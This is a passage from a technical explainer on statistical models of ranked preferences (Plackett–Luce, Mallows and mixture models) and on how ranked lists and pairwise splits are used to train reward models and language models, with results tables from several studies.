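1. Fit the utilities to the first choices alone and record the log-likelihood.
2. Fit them again to the later stages alone.
3. Fit one set of utilities to all the stages.
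4. Add the first two log-likelihoods, subtract the third and double the result.

If the model is right and the sample is large, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each utility gap. Three answers have two gaps, so a statistic above 5.99 rejects the model at the 5 per cent level. For longer lists, the analyst can compare the top half of the stages with the bottom half.

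The table shows the weights that each method converges to in the running example.

| How annotators rank | First choices | Second choices | Full-ranking estimator | All-pairs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax model | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Half the scale at the second stage | 4, 2, 1 | 2, 1.41, 1 | 2.98, 1.56, 1 | 3.16, 1.65, 1 |
| From the worst upward | 5.82, 2.73, 1 | 2, 1.67, 1 | 3.67, 1.85, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |
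| One ranking in ten is random | 3.38, 1.79, 1 | 3.27, 1.91, 1 | 3.39, 1.85, 1 | 3.39, 1.84, 1 |

An 80 per cent chance of detecting worst-first rankings takes about 190 rankings, and the same chance of detecting the loss of care takes about 390. Random rankings shrink the estimates from both stages by similar amounts, so detecting them this way would take more than 10,000 rankings. Repeating lists without telling the rankers, or including obviously bad answers, would expose random rankings with far less data.

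A failed test doesn't identify the cause. Careless and worst-first annotators both make the second stage look noisier, and so can normally distributed noise or disagreement between annotators. Running the test on the reversed lists doesn't distinguish careless annotators from worst-first ones well, because true worst-first rankings would pass and the careless rankings in the table usually would too, unless the analyst had thousands of them.

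Comparing the lists with separately collected pairs is more informative. Annotators who rank from worst to best put A above C in 80 per cent of rankings, just as they would if they saw only those two answers. Annotators who lose care as shown in the table put A above C in only 76 per cent.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) provides a formal test of whether two sets of pairwise comparisons have the same underlying probabilities, with essentially no assumptions about those probabilities. With d items and k comparisons of each pair in each set, the smallest typical difference the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(kd). The test requires independent comparisons, so the analyst should take only one random pair, or several disjoint pairs, from each list. Even disjoint pairs may be dependent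 if the softmax model is wrong, so one pair per list is safer.

The preferences people express can depend on how researchers ask for them. Rastogi and colleagues compared people's direct choices between items with choices inferred from their numerical ratings, and found a statistically significant difference. Ranked lists and pairwise comparisons might also differ, so an analyst should test for a difference before combining them.

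### Other models of rankings

Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise changes both the calculations and the choice of split. The probability of a ranking of ten items no longer has a simple formula and requires an integral over several dimensions. The probability for a pair is easy to calculate because the difference between two normal errors is also normal. If each error has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that A beats B is Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

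Splitting rankings into pairs saves much more computation with normal noise than with Gumbel noise. Zhao and Xia simulated rankings of ten items with normal noise and fitted the model to all the pairs in each ranking. This was faster and more accurate than an earlier method that matched predicted averages to observed ones. Using only the pairs that include the first-place item would save more time, but the estimates aren't consistent under normal noise.

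Correlated noise is harder to estimate from pairs. The results for each pair depend only on its utility gap relative to the noise in that comparison, as in He and Natenzon's model. If A usually beats B, the gap may be large, or the two may share most of their noise. Whole rankings contain evidence about the correlations, such as how often the car comes between the buses, and splitting the rankings into pairs discards that evidence.

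The Mallows model does without utilities. It assumes a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it:

P(ranking) is proportional to exp(−β × distance from the central ranking)

The Mallows model makes a ranking less probable the further it is from a central ranking, and the number β controls how tightly the rankings cluster around that center. The distance is often Kendall's, which counts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. With this distance, if the central ranking is ABC, the model gives ACB and BAC the same probability, so it can't show whether B is closer in quality to A or to C.

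Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, also learn the distance metric from the data. For each item, they take the difference between its place in a ranking and its place in the central ranking, raise this to a power α and add up the results. A lower α makes large upsets relatively more likely. They estimated α at about 1.09 for American college basketball rankings and 0.44 for college football, and their model consistently outperformed Plackett–Luce on this data. They also prove that their estimates of the central ranking, α and β are consistent.

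Tang and Feng adapt a Mallows model with a different distance to train language models. Their loss for choosing the best answer is roughly a count of the rejected answers that the model scores above the chosen one. Each such answer adds only a limited amount, so a single corrupted label has less influence than it does under the Plackett–Luce loss, which keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in the order opposite to the label.

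Context-dependent models let an item's utility depend on which other items are available. A simple version adjusts A's utility for each other item present, so A might look better beside B than beside C. With nine items, there could be 72 adjustments. The analyst can still multiply the probabilities of the stages to get the probability of a ranking, because the items remaining at each stage are known. Splitting the ranking into pairs discards this information and mixes comparisons made in different contexts.

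The table lists the splits that remain consistent under each model, assuming that the analyst uses the correct formula for the pairs.

| Model | Consistent splits |
|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | Any that compare an item with everything below it, including all pairs |
| Softmax from the worst upward | Any that compare an item with everything above it, including all pairs |
| Independent normal noise | All pairs only |
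| Correlated noise | None in general, unless the analyst already knows the correlations |
| Mallows with Kendall's distance | Any split recovers the order by majority vote, but there are no utilities to estimate |
| Context-dependent utilities | None in general |

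## Rankings from people who disagree

Suppose half the annotators always rank three answers ABC and the other half always rank them CBA. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, so an analyst who sees only pairs would fit equal weights and conclude that annotators are indifferent. A few full rankings are enough to rule this out, because indifferent annotators would return all six orders equally often, and the chance that ten of their rankings would all be ABC or CBA is about 1 in 59,000.

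Fitting one utility function to the whole rankings still hides the disagreement. As in the earlier example with one ranking of each kind, the full-ranking estimator gives B the largest weight. It predicts that B comes first 41 per cent of the time, although B never does. The analyst needs a model with more than one utility function to use the evidence in the rankings.

### Mixtures of Plackett–Luce models

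A mixture of Plackett–Luce models assumes that annotators belong to k groups, each with its own utilities. If group g makes up a share α(g) of the annotators, the probability of a ranking is

P(ranking) = α(1) × P₁(ranking) + … + α(k) × P_k(ranking)

where P₁ is the Plackett–Luce probability with the first group's weights, and so on.

For example, suppose half the annotators have weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half have weights of 1, 2 and 4. In 210 typical rankings, ABC and CBA appear 45 times each and the other four orders 30 times each. Within every pair, each answer still ranks higher half the time. The full-ranking estimator converges to weights of 1, 1.06 and 1, which looks like indifference, although each annotator prefers their favourite answer to their least favourite four times in five. With about 200 rankings, counting how often ABC and CBA appear would have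 an 80 per cent chance of detecting the split.

### How many items it takes

Detecting a split is easier than working out what each group wants. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, studied when complete rankings of m items identify the shares and weights of k groups:

- If m is 2k−1 or less, some different mixtures give every ranking the same probability.
- If m is at least 4, rankings always identify a mixture of two groups.
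- If m is at least 6, rankings identify almost all mixtures of up to ⌊(m−2)/2⌋! groups. (Halve m−2, round down and take the factorial.)

"Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception. This property, called generic identifiability, holds for two groups with six items, six groups with eight or nine items, and 24 groups with ten.

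Rankings of three items are not enough to identify two groups of annotators, and the proof shows how to construct examples. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators have weights of 4, 3 and 3 for A, B and C, and 30 per cent have weights of 8, 1 and 1. Everyone likes A best. In another population, 80 per cent have weights of 3, 1 and 1, and 20 per cent have weights of 1, 2 and 2, so a fifth of annotators like A least. Both populations put A first in 52 per cent of rankings, second in 29 per cent and last in 19 per cent. Each of the six possible orders has the same frequency in both populations, so no number of these rankings could show whether anyone likes A least.

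B and C are interchangeable in every group, so only A's place carries information. The probabilities of its three possible places sum to one, which leaves two independent values. The mixture has three unknowns: A's relative weight in each group and the size of the first group. So the rankings can't determine all three. The opening example avoids this problem because its annotators never vary their rankings, and no single set of utilities produces both ABC and CBA without also producing other rankings.

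Zhao and colleagues warn against overinterpreting fitted groups. An earlier study fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election. The first result applies to four groups when there are fewer than eight items, and the third result doesn't cover five items, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

Annotators don't always have to rank every item. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, two groups are identifiable from each person's top three items in order, or from the top two plus separate pairwise comparisons.

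### What anonymous pairs leave out

When each comparison comes from a different unknown person, the data for a pair of items A and B reduce to one number, the share of people who prefer A. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split fits three different populations. Everyone may be choosing at random, two camps may hold fixed and opposite views, or people may have no preference but have to choose because the form doesn't let them say so.

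Comparing more pairs doesn't necessarily help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider utilities that are linear in the features. If half the annotators have coefficients β and the other half have −β, each option in every pair wins half the time, whatever β is. For example, the groups with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 4 would produce the same pairwise data as groups with weights of 16, 4, 1 and 1, 4, 16, whose preferences are twice as strong relative to their noise.

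But under the softmax assumption, groups can sometimes be separated even from anonymous pairs. Five items have ten pairwise probabilities, while a mixture of two groups has nine unknowns: four weight ratios for each group and one share. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that with five or more items, the pairs identify almost all such mixtures.

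Evenly balanced camps are among the exceptions. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two populations. In one, people who like A also like B, and in the other, people who like A dislike B, yet every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both. The theorem also assumes exactly two groups with exact softmax noise, and it doesn't establish how much data an analyst would need, so it is a weak basis for collecting only pairs.

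Chidambaram and colleagues recommend asking each person to choose the best of three answers. They use a result from econometrics to show that one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of coefficients, given unlimited people and enough variety in the features. In the example with 210 rankings, A and C each come first 75 times and B only 60 times, so first choices alone distinguish this population from an indifferent one. Detecting the difference takes about 750 choices, compared with 200 full rankings.

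This is consistent with the result that three items are too few for two groups. That result applies to a fixed set of items with unrelated weights, whereas shared features let an analyst combine evidence from many different lists.

Without such features, even lists of three can fail to show which preferences the same people hold. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and two equal groups, one that always ranks them ABCD and one that always ranks them BADC. If the groups instead ranked them ABDC and BACD, any three answers would still get the same rankings in the same proportions. Any three answers include A and B or C and D, but never both pairs, so these lists can't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

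Asking the same identified person a question more than once supplies some of the missing evidence. In the population with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 4, two randomly chosen annotators disagree about A and C half the time. If one annotator answers the question twice, the two answers differ only 32 per cent of the time. For indifferent annotators, both figures would be 50 per cent. Saravanan and colleagues prove, without assuming softmax noise, that the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement. The method assumes that the two answers are independent given the person's views, so an annotator who remembers their first answer will seem more decided than they are. Letting people abstain distinguishes having no preference from choosing at random.

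Comparisons of different pairs by the same person also help, because they show which preferences go together. A ranking provides such comparisons even when annotators are anonymous, because one person made the whole list. A dataset of pairs that records who made each comparison can therefore replace some rankings.

### Learning several utility functions

A common way to fit a mixture is the expectation–maximisation algorithm, which first uses the current utilities to calculate how likely each ranking is to have come from each group. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and the weights for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 1 in the first group and 1, 2 and 4 in the second. The ranking ABC then has a probability of 40/105 in the first group and 5/105 in the second, so it came from the first with probability 8/9. Three such rankings from the same annotator would raise this to 99.8 per cent. The algorithm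 then refits each group's utilities, weighting every ranking by these probabilities, and repeats both steps. Unlike the likelihood for a single group, the mixture likelihood can have local maxima below the global one, so the result may depend on the starting values.

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) used a Bayesian version of the mixture to teach robots. In one task, a robot had to put a banana on a shelf. The middle shelf was for fruit but had no room, the top one held cooked meals, and the bottom one had plenty of space but was for toys. People reasonably disagreed about which was best. Sorting the data by person wouldn't always solve this, because one person can have several sets of preferences. For example, a normally timid driver may want something different when in a hurry.

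Each ranking covered six recorded robot movements, the minimum for which the theorem on almost all mixtures covers two groups. In simulations with 100 pairs of artificial experts, a model with two reward functions became more accurate over 15 rankings, while the typical error of a model with one reward function stayed roughly constant.

Myers and colleagues also chose each list to be as informative as possible about the groups' utilities and shares. They tested this with 24 people who ranked flights of a simulated lunar lander. For each list, they told the participant to favour either a soft landing (with probability 0.6) or as long a flight as possible (with probability 0.4), and the algorithm didn't receive this instruction. After nine or ten chosen lists, it predicted new rankings as well as it did after 15 random ones. In the banana task, with 26 people working in pairs, choosing the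 lists ultimately reduced the number needed by only about 10 per cent. The analyst must specify the number of reward functions in advance, but may be able to find the right number by fitting the model with several and comparing the results.

Li and colleagues fit mixtures to two language-model datasets. In UltraFeedback, four answers to each prompt are ranked by four criteria: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Li and colleagues treated each criterion as a group and hid the labels. The second dataset, Persona, has pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles. Lists in language-model data are often too short for the number of groups, and both of these datasets have far fewer answers per list than the theorem requires.

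The MoPLEx method lengthens each list with answers generated by the base language model and treats them as ranked below all the original answers. It then trains a small add-on to the language model for each group. To save computation, it calculates exact scores for a few answers and estimates the rest from the slopes of those scores, with an error below 5 per cent.

The table gives accuracies on new prompts. For the alternatives, it shows the best result from two methods with a single utility function and from three that fit mixtures to pairs, including one by Chidambaram and colleagues.

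| Method | Group identified, UltraFeedback | Group identified, Persona | Pairs ordered correctly, UltraFeedback | Pairs ordered correctly, Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single utility function | – | – | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Mixture fitted to pairs | 27.2% | 19.6% | 60.6% | 53.2% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

Most of the improvement on UltraFeedback came from allowing several groups. Replacing the mixture with a single model cut the share of correctly ordered pairs from 75.0 to 65.5 per cent. Leaving out the generated answers cut it to 70.7 per cent, and splitting the rankings into pairs cut it to 71.6 per cent. The last two drops are not much larger than the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence that whole rankings matter here.

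It is also unclear why the generated answers help. Li and colleagues prove that longer lists can identify the groups, but the proof depends on the probabilities of rankings in which generated answers reach the top places, and the training data always put them last. On Persona, each list contains one real comparison, and the rest of its order is assumed to be the same for all the groups. They consider this assumption reasonable because over 81 per cent of generated answers scored below the originals on UltraFeedback, but it adds no new judgements from annotators.

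### One utility function for a mixed population

Developers usually fit a single reward model even when annotators disagree. If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley–Terry model orders the answers by their Borda count, a voting method that gives an answer one point for each answer a voter ranks below it.

The link follows because each answer's observed and expected wins are equal at the best fit. An answer with a higher fitted utility has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its expected total is higher, and therefore so is its observed total. This is true however the annotators disagree. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, credit the result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation also follows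 the Borda count.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators always rank ABC and the other 40 per cent always rank BCA. For every 100 annotators, A gets 120 points, B 140 and C 40. The Bradley–Terry weights for A, B and C are 3.46, 4.69 and 1, so the model predicts that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of annotators prefer A. The full-ranking estimator also puts B first, with weights of 2.22, 3.63 and 1, but both methods would put A first if C were removed from the list.

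B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 per cent of annotators rank A last. But B's victory depends on which other answers the developer happened to include.

The fitted utility isn't the population's average utility either. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators choose A over B nine times in ten, and the other 40 per cent choose B 999 times in 1,000. A wins 54 per cent of comparisons, but the average utility gap favours B by 1.4, assuming everyone's choices are equally noisy. A single group with a slight preference for A would produce the same data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that anonymous preferences can't identify average utility in general. But a developer can learn the policy that maximises average utility if every type of user gives feedback.

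### Axioms from voting theory

Ge and colleagues test reward learning against two standard requirements for voting rules. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one answer to another, the resulting ranking must place the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the result must be that ranking. They prove that when utilities are a weighted sum of features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model can violate both requirements, as can a wide class of similar methods.

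The second failure already occurs with the annotators who rank ABC and BCA. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the result should be ABC, but the fitted order is BAC.

An example that violates a unanimous preference is more elaborate, and this one is based on the construction in the proof. Suppose utility depends on an answer's detail and warmth, and three answers have (detail, warmth) scores of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each has a near-copy with 0.1 less detail, and the third answer's copy also has 0.05 more warmth. Sixty per cent of annotators give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3, while the others give detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0. If they rank without noise, everyone prefers the third answer's copy to the original, the first group because it is warmer and the second because it is less detailed.

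Fitting one utility function to all 15 pairs gives a value of about 0.22 per unit of detail and 0.09 per unit of warmth. The copy loses 0.022 for its missing detail and gains less than 0.005 for its warmth, so the function ranks it below the original. This contradicts the rankers' unanimous preference because the other 14 comparisons largely determine the coefficients.

One could reply that this failure comes from restricting utilities to weighted sums. Noothigattu and colleagues had found that the Bradley–Terry model satisfies Pareto optimality when each answer can have any utility, so a flexible neural network might avoid the problem on answers that annotators have compared. Ge and colleagues respond that a reward model must generalise to new answers, which requires some restriction, and that a network with its earlier layers fixed is linear in the features it has learned. Flexibility wouldn't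 ensure majority consistency, because the Borda count violates it even when utilities are unrestricted.

Another reply is that majority rule is the wrong standard when people are judging the same fact, such as whether a proof is correct. Disagreement is then mostly error, so estimating a common utility makes sense. Ge and colleagues accept this but argue that voting axioms are more suitable when people disagree because of their values. They propose leximax Copeland, a rule that uses the number of other answers each answer beats by a majority and adds Pareto optimality as a constraint. It satisfies both axioms. The constraint is necessary because, as they prove, no rule based only on majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality with linear utilities.

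Developers who can estimate separate utilities for each group can choose how to combine them. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret across groups, where a group's regret is the utility it loses compared with its own best policy. If one group gives answers A, B and C weights of 4, 2 and 1, and another gives them weights of 1, 2 and 4, always giving A leaves the second group with a regret of 1.39, while always giving B leaves each group with a regret of 0.69.

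A language model can also offer several answers and let the user choose. In the opening example, offering A and C gives every user their favourite. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies how well this can work for any mixture of preferences, including mixtures of Plackett–Luce models. With k answers, the best possible guarantee is that a random user will prefer one of them to a competing model's single answer with probability k/(k+1), which is 80 per cent for four answers. A model can achieve this by sampling its answers independently, but only if training preserves enough variety. If training makes the model always give the majority's favourite, the extra answers are copies of the first.

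## Ranked lists in reward-model training

OpenAI used ranked lists to train the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to rank four to nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that when the pairs from every prompt were shuffled into one dataset, a single pass made the reward model overfit. In a list of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so one pass shows the model the same answer eight times. The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together, so that the whole list contributes to a single update. This can also save computation, because the model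 scores each of the nine answers once, whereas 36 separate pairs would take 72 scores. The loss is still the one obtained by splitting the list into all its pairs.

Lambert adds that developers divide the loss by the number of pairs, so that prompts with more answers don't dominate. This reduces statistical efficiency. When answers are about equally good, the pairs from a list of nine carry as much information as 10.8 independent comparisons and those from a list of four only 3.6, yet both lists get the same weight. If utilities depend on a few shared features and half the lists have each length, weighting lists equally is 75 per cent as efficient as the best weighting, while weighting pairs equally is 94 per cent as efficient. For a large network, though, avoiding overfitting probably matters more than this loss of efficiency.

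Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao, who had helped prove that the full-ranking estimator is more efficient than splitting rankings into pairs, put it into practice in 2023 with three colleagues. Their dataset, Nectar, has 183,000 prompts. According to Finxter's *Starling-7B*, they collected answers from seven language models and had GPT-4 rank the answers. The rankings yield 3.8 million pairs, or 21 per prompt, but under the softmax model with equal utilities they would carry only as much information as 1.6 million independent comparisons.

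According to PromptLayer's *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, Starling's developers trained a reward model on these rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss, starting from Llama-2-7B-Chat and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then used the reward model to train a chatbot, Starling-7B, which scored 8.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of test questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. According to the developers' description in Hugging Face's *Starling LM 7B alpha 3.0bpw h6 exl2*, the chatbot was ahead of every model at the time except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

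Starling differed from InstructGPT in its loss, the source of its labels and its underlying model, so its score doesn't show that the ranking loss helped. Comparisons between lists and pairs often have a similar problem, because a list also gives the model more answers to learn from. Testing the loss alone requires training one model with each loss, on identical rankings and for the same number of updates.

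### More answers for each prompt

Tang and Feng generated five answers to each of about 64,000 prompts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ranked them by their scores from the Skywork reward model. They trained the same language model on these lists in several ways. The table shows how often a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the trained models' answers to those of older GPT-4 models on two sets of test questions. The first column adjusts for answer length.

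| Training method | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst, softmax (ordinary DPO) | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 1.5 |
| Best of five, softmax | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 3.5 |
| Top two in order, softmax | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 3.5 |
| Top two, split into all pairs | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| Best against worst, Mallows | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 1.5 |
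| Best of five, Mallows | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 3.5 |
| Top two in order, Mallows | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 3.5 |

With the softmax loss, training on the best of five answers instead of the best and worst raised the unadjusted AlpacaEval score by eight points. The length-adjusted score hardly changed, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. The advantage on Arena-Hard also disappeared when Tang and Feng used GPT-5-mini as the judge. Ordinary DPO then scored 25.9 per cent, against 25.1 for the best of five and 24.9 for the top two.

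Any remaining benefit could come from extra data alone, since the list methods train on 2.5 times as many answers. With the softmax loss, using the order of answers below first place did not measurably improve results. With the Mallows loss, using the top one, two, three or four places gave unadjusted scores of 51.2, 53.0, 52.6 and 51.1, each with a standard error of about 1.7. Tang and Feng suggest that lower places add noise because they are harder to order reliably.

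The Mallows top-two method reportedly matched ordinary DPO with roughly 40 per cent of the prompts. It used five answers per prompt and DPO used two, so both used about the same number of answers, and the result doesn't show that a model learns more from an answer when it is in a list. The Mallows loss also reportedly beat ordinary DPO on unadjusted scores when both used only the best and worst answers.

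Developers can add answers without ranking them. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare one good answer with several unranked flawed ones, using the softmax probability that the good answer comes first. To produce the flawed answers, they remove or reverse some of an instruction's requirements and have a language model follow the altered version. They report that using several flawed answers gave a stronger training signal.

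Blume and colleagues separated the effect of extra answers from the effect of their order more directly. They used chains of video captions in which the first caption was accurate and each later one added an error. Ordinary DPO used only the first two captions of each chain, a second method compared the first caption with all the others as an unordered group, and the Plackett–Luce loss used the whole order.

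A language model then graded new captions for relevance from 1 to 10. For two video models tested on the PE-Video dataset, ordinary DPO scored 7.57 and 7.33, the unordered group 7.57 and 7.35, and the full order 7.67 and 7.46. The extra captions alone therefore added almost nothing. The last two methods used the same captions, so the gain of about 0.1 must come from the order or the form of the loss. Freezing the part of one model that processes the video nearly eliminated the gain over DPO.

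Human judges noticed little difference between the methods. They preferred the full-order method's captions to those from ordinary DPO for 56 of 100 videos, and to those from the unordered method for 53. Choosing at random would produce a split at least as uneven as 56 to 44 more than a quarter of the time.

Longer lists brought no clear benefit when Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked pictures of the arm's attempts by how close each was to completing the task. These rankings trained a reward model, which in turn trained the arm. After a warm-up, the researchers asked for four rankings in each of 182 rounds.

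The table gives the average success rate over five training runs. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the Plackett–Luce loss and the second is for splitting each ranking into all its pairs.

| Task | Separate pairs | Lists of 3 | Lists of 4 | Lists of 5 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 89% | 74% / 83% | 86% / 84% | 81% / 89% | 86% |
| Close door | 39% | 40% / 44% | 48% / 52% | 54% / 47% | 100% |
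| Press button | 38% | 22% / 36% | 41% / 45% | 26% / 7% | 88% |

Four rankings of five pictures show the model 20 pictures, while four pairs show it eight. If the softmax model held and the pictures were about equally good, the rankings would carry as much information as 21.7 independent comparisons, rather than the four that the pairs provide. But the average success rate over the three tasks was 55 per cent with separate pairs, 54 per cent with the Plackett–Luce loss on lists of five, and 48 per cent when the lists were split into pairs.

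The number of labels did seem to matter when it was very small. With one ranking of three pictures per round, worth about 2.3 comparisons, the arm opened the drawer in 49 per cent of tests with the Plackett–Luce loss and 55 per cent with splitting. But results varied between runs, from 0 to 85 per cent with Plackett–Luce and from 0 to 100 per cent with splitting.

### A different loss on the same rankings

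When direct preference optimisation starts, the language model is identical to the reference model, so every answer has an implied utility of zero. The first slopes therefore depend only on each answer's place in the list. The table shows these slopes for five answers. A positive number means that training raises the answer's score.

| Place | Best against worst | Best of five | Top two, softmax | Top two, all pairs | Whole ranking | All ten pairs |
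|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.45 | −1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.45 | −1 | −0.28 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.45 | −1 | −1.28 | −2 |

The pattern within a column matters more than its overall size, which developers can offset by changing the learning rate. The whole-ranking loss most strongly lowers the last answer's score, whereas the loss for choosing the best of five mainly raises the winner's score.

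The two top-two columns are almost proportional, with a correlation of 0.99, so it is surprising that Tang and Feng got such different results from the two methods. The split version scored nine points lower on unadjusted AlpacaEval and six points lower on Arena-Hard, and did worse than ordinary DPO. The gap can't come from a biased choice of pairs, because the split compares each of the first two answers with everything below it, as the rule for consistent splits requires.

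Overfitting is a more likely explanation. The split turns each list into seven pairs, and training took nearly eight times as long as with one pair per list. Tang and Feng therefore seem to have treated every pair as a separate example, which had caused InstructGPT's reward model to overfit. The losses were compared on the same rankings but probably with different numbers of updates, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

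Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They trained each method on 1,675 lists of five answers, with the same number of updates. Because a list of five contains ten pairs, their pairwise batches held ten pairs for every list in a listwise batch. They then tested whether the trained model gave higher probability, averaged over answer length, to the answers that a reward model had ranked higher.

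The table shows the rank correlation between the two orders on new prompts, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they have no relationship. The models are from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Training method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| DPO on whole rankings (Plackett–Luce) | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
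| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

The Plackett–Luce loss beat pairwise DPO for all three models, but only by 0.013, 0.005 and 0.005. Extra data can't explain the difference. The middle model's gain is about the size of the standard errors, while the other two gains are about six times the uncertainty from variation between training runs.

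The robot experiment found no reliable difference between the two losses. Splitting had the higher average success rate in six of the nine comparisons. The only difference that looked significant, 26 against 7 per cent for pressing the button with lists of five, was no longer significant after a correction for making nine comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues used the same procedure for both losses, but each run collected its own pictures and rankings as the arm learned, so the data weren't identical.

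This null result is consistent with the theory. Under the softmax model, splitting lists of three to five items loses little efficiency, and five noisy training runs are too few to detect such a small loss. Lee and colleagues' one-pass learner did slightly better with splitting, and splitting in MoPLEx reduced accuracy by little more than the variation between runs.

Haldar and colleagues' method, f-RPO, changed the loss more radically and had a bigger effect. It divides the answers into a better group and a worse group, and trains the model to tell them apart. An answer can belong to both groups, with a weight in each that depends on its rank. In a list of five, the top answer makes up 40 per cent of the better group and the bottom answer makes up 54 per cent of the worse group. An f-divergence, such as total variation or reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the two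 groups differ.

Haldar and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini compare four trained models with their untrained versions. Models trained with the total-variation loss won between 55 and 95 per cent of comparisons, and those trained with the Plackett–Luce loss on the same rankings won between 49 and 69 per cent. All four started as base models, which hadn't learned to follow instructions, so some of these wins may reflect learning to answer questions. The Plackett–Luce loss depends only on differences between scores, but f-RPO also depends on each answer's own score, which may help a base model learn to produce good answers.

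f-RPO is less suited to estimating utilities. Haldar and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, its best-fitting scores never reverse the true order. With reverse KL, the gap between two scores depends on how often answers of that quality end up in the better group, which also depends on the other answers available. With total variation, the best-fitting scores go to infinity in either direction.

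Blume and colleagues tried a hinge loss on their caption chains. It covers every pair but penalises the model only when a worse caption scores higher, so it doesn't keep widening the gap between captions that are already in the right order. The Plackett–Luce loss gave better relevance scores, by 0.09 for one model and 0.12 for the other, but the hinge loss matched or beat it on some other measures. The all-pairs split uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which does keep widening the gaps, so this comparison doesn't test it.

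### Rankings made by sorting scores

Tang and Feng made their lists by sorting the scores of a reward model, and Haldar and colleagues sorted the scores of the same model. Sorting the same scores always gives the same order, so the lists for any one prompt contain none of the reversals that reveal the sizes of utility gaps.

The consistency theorems assume noisy rankings, so they don't apply directly to sorted scores. Both the Plackett–Luce loss and the all-pairs loss keep falling as the gaps between predicted rewards widen, so the gaps in the trained model depend on the number of updates, the learning rate and the limits of the network. The efficiency figures don't apply either, because they measure how well an estimator averages out random noise.

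Sorting also discards the size of the gaps between scores, which the developer already has. In Haldar and colleagues' data, the median gap between the best and worst scores in a list was 17.9. If the scores were utilities with standard Gumbel noise, the odds in favour of the best answer over the worst would be about 60 million to 1. A list with a gap of only 2 produces the same kind of ranking, and the losses treat the two lists alike.

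A developer who wants to keep the gaps between scores can train on them directly. The developer can also add fresh Gumbel noise to every score before sorting, and repeat this many times for each prompt. The resulting lists follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly, so the theorems apply again. The estimates would then converge to the reward model's scores, including any mistakes in them.

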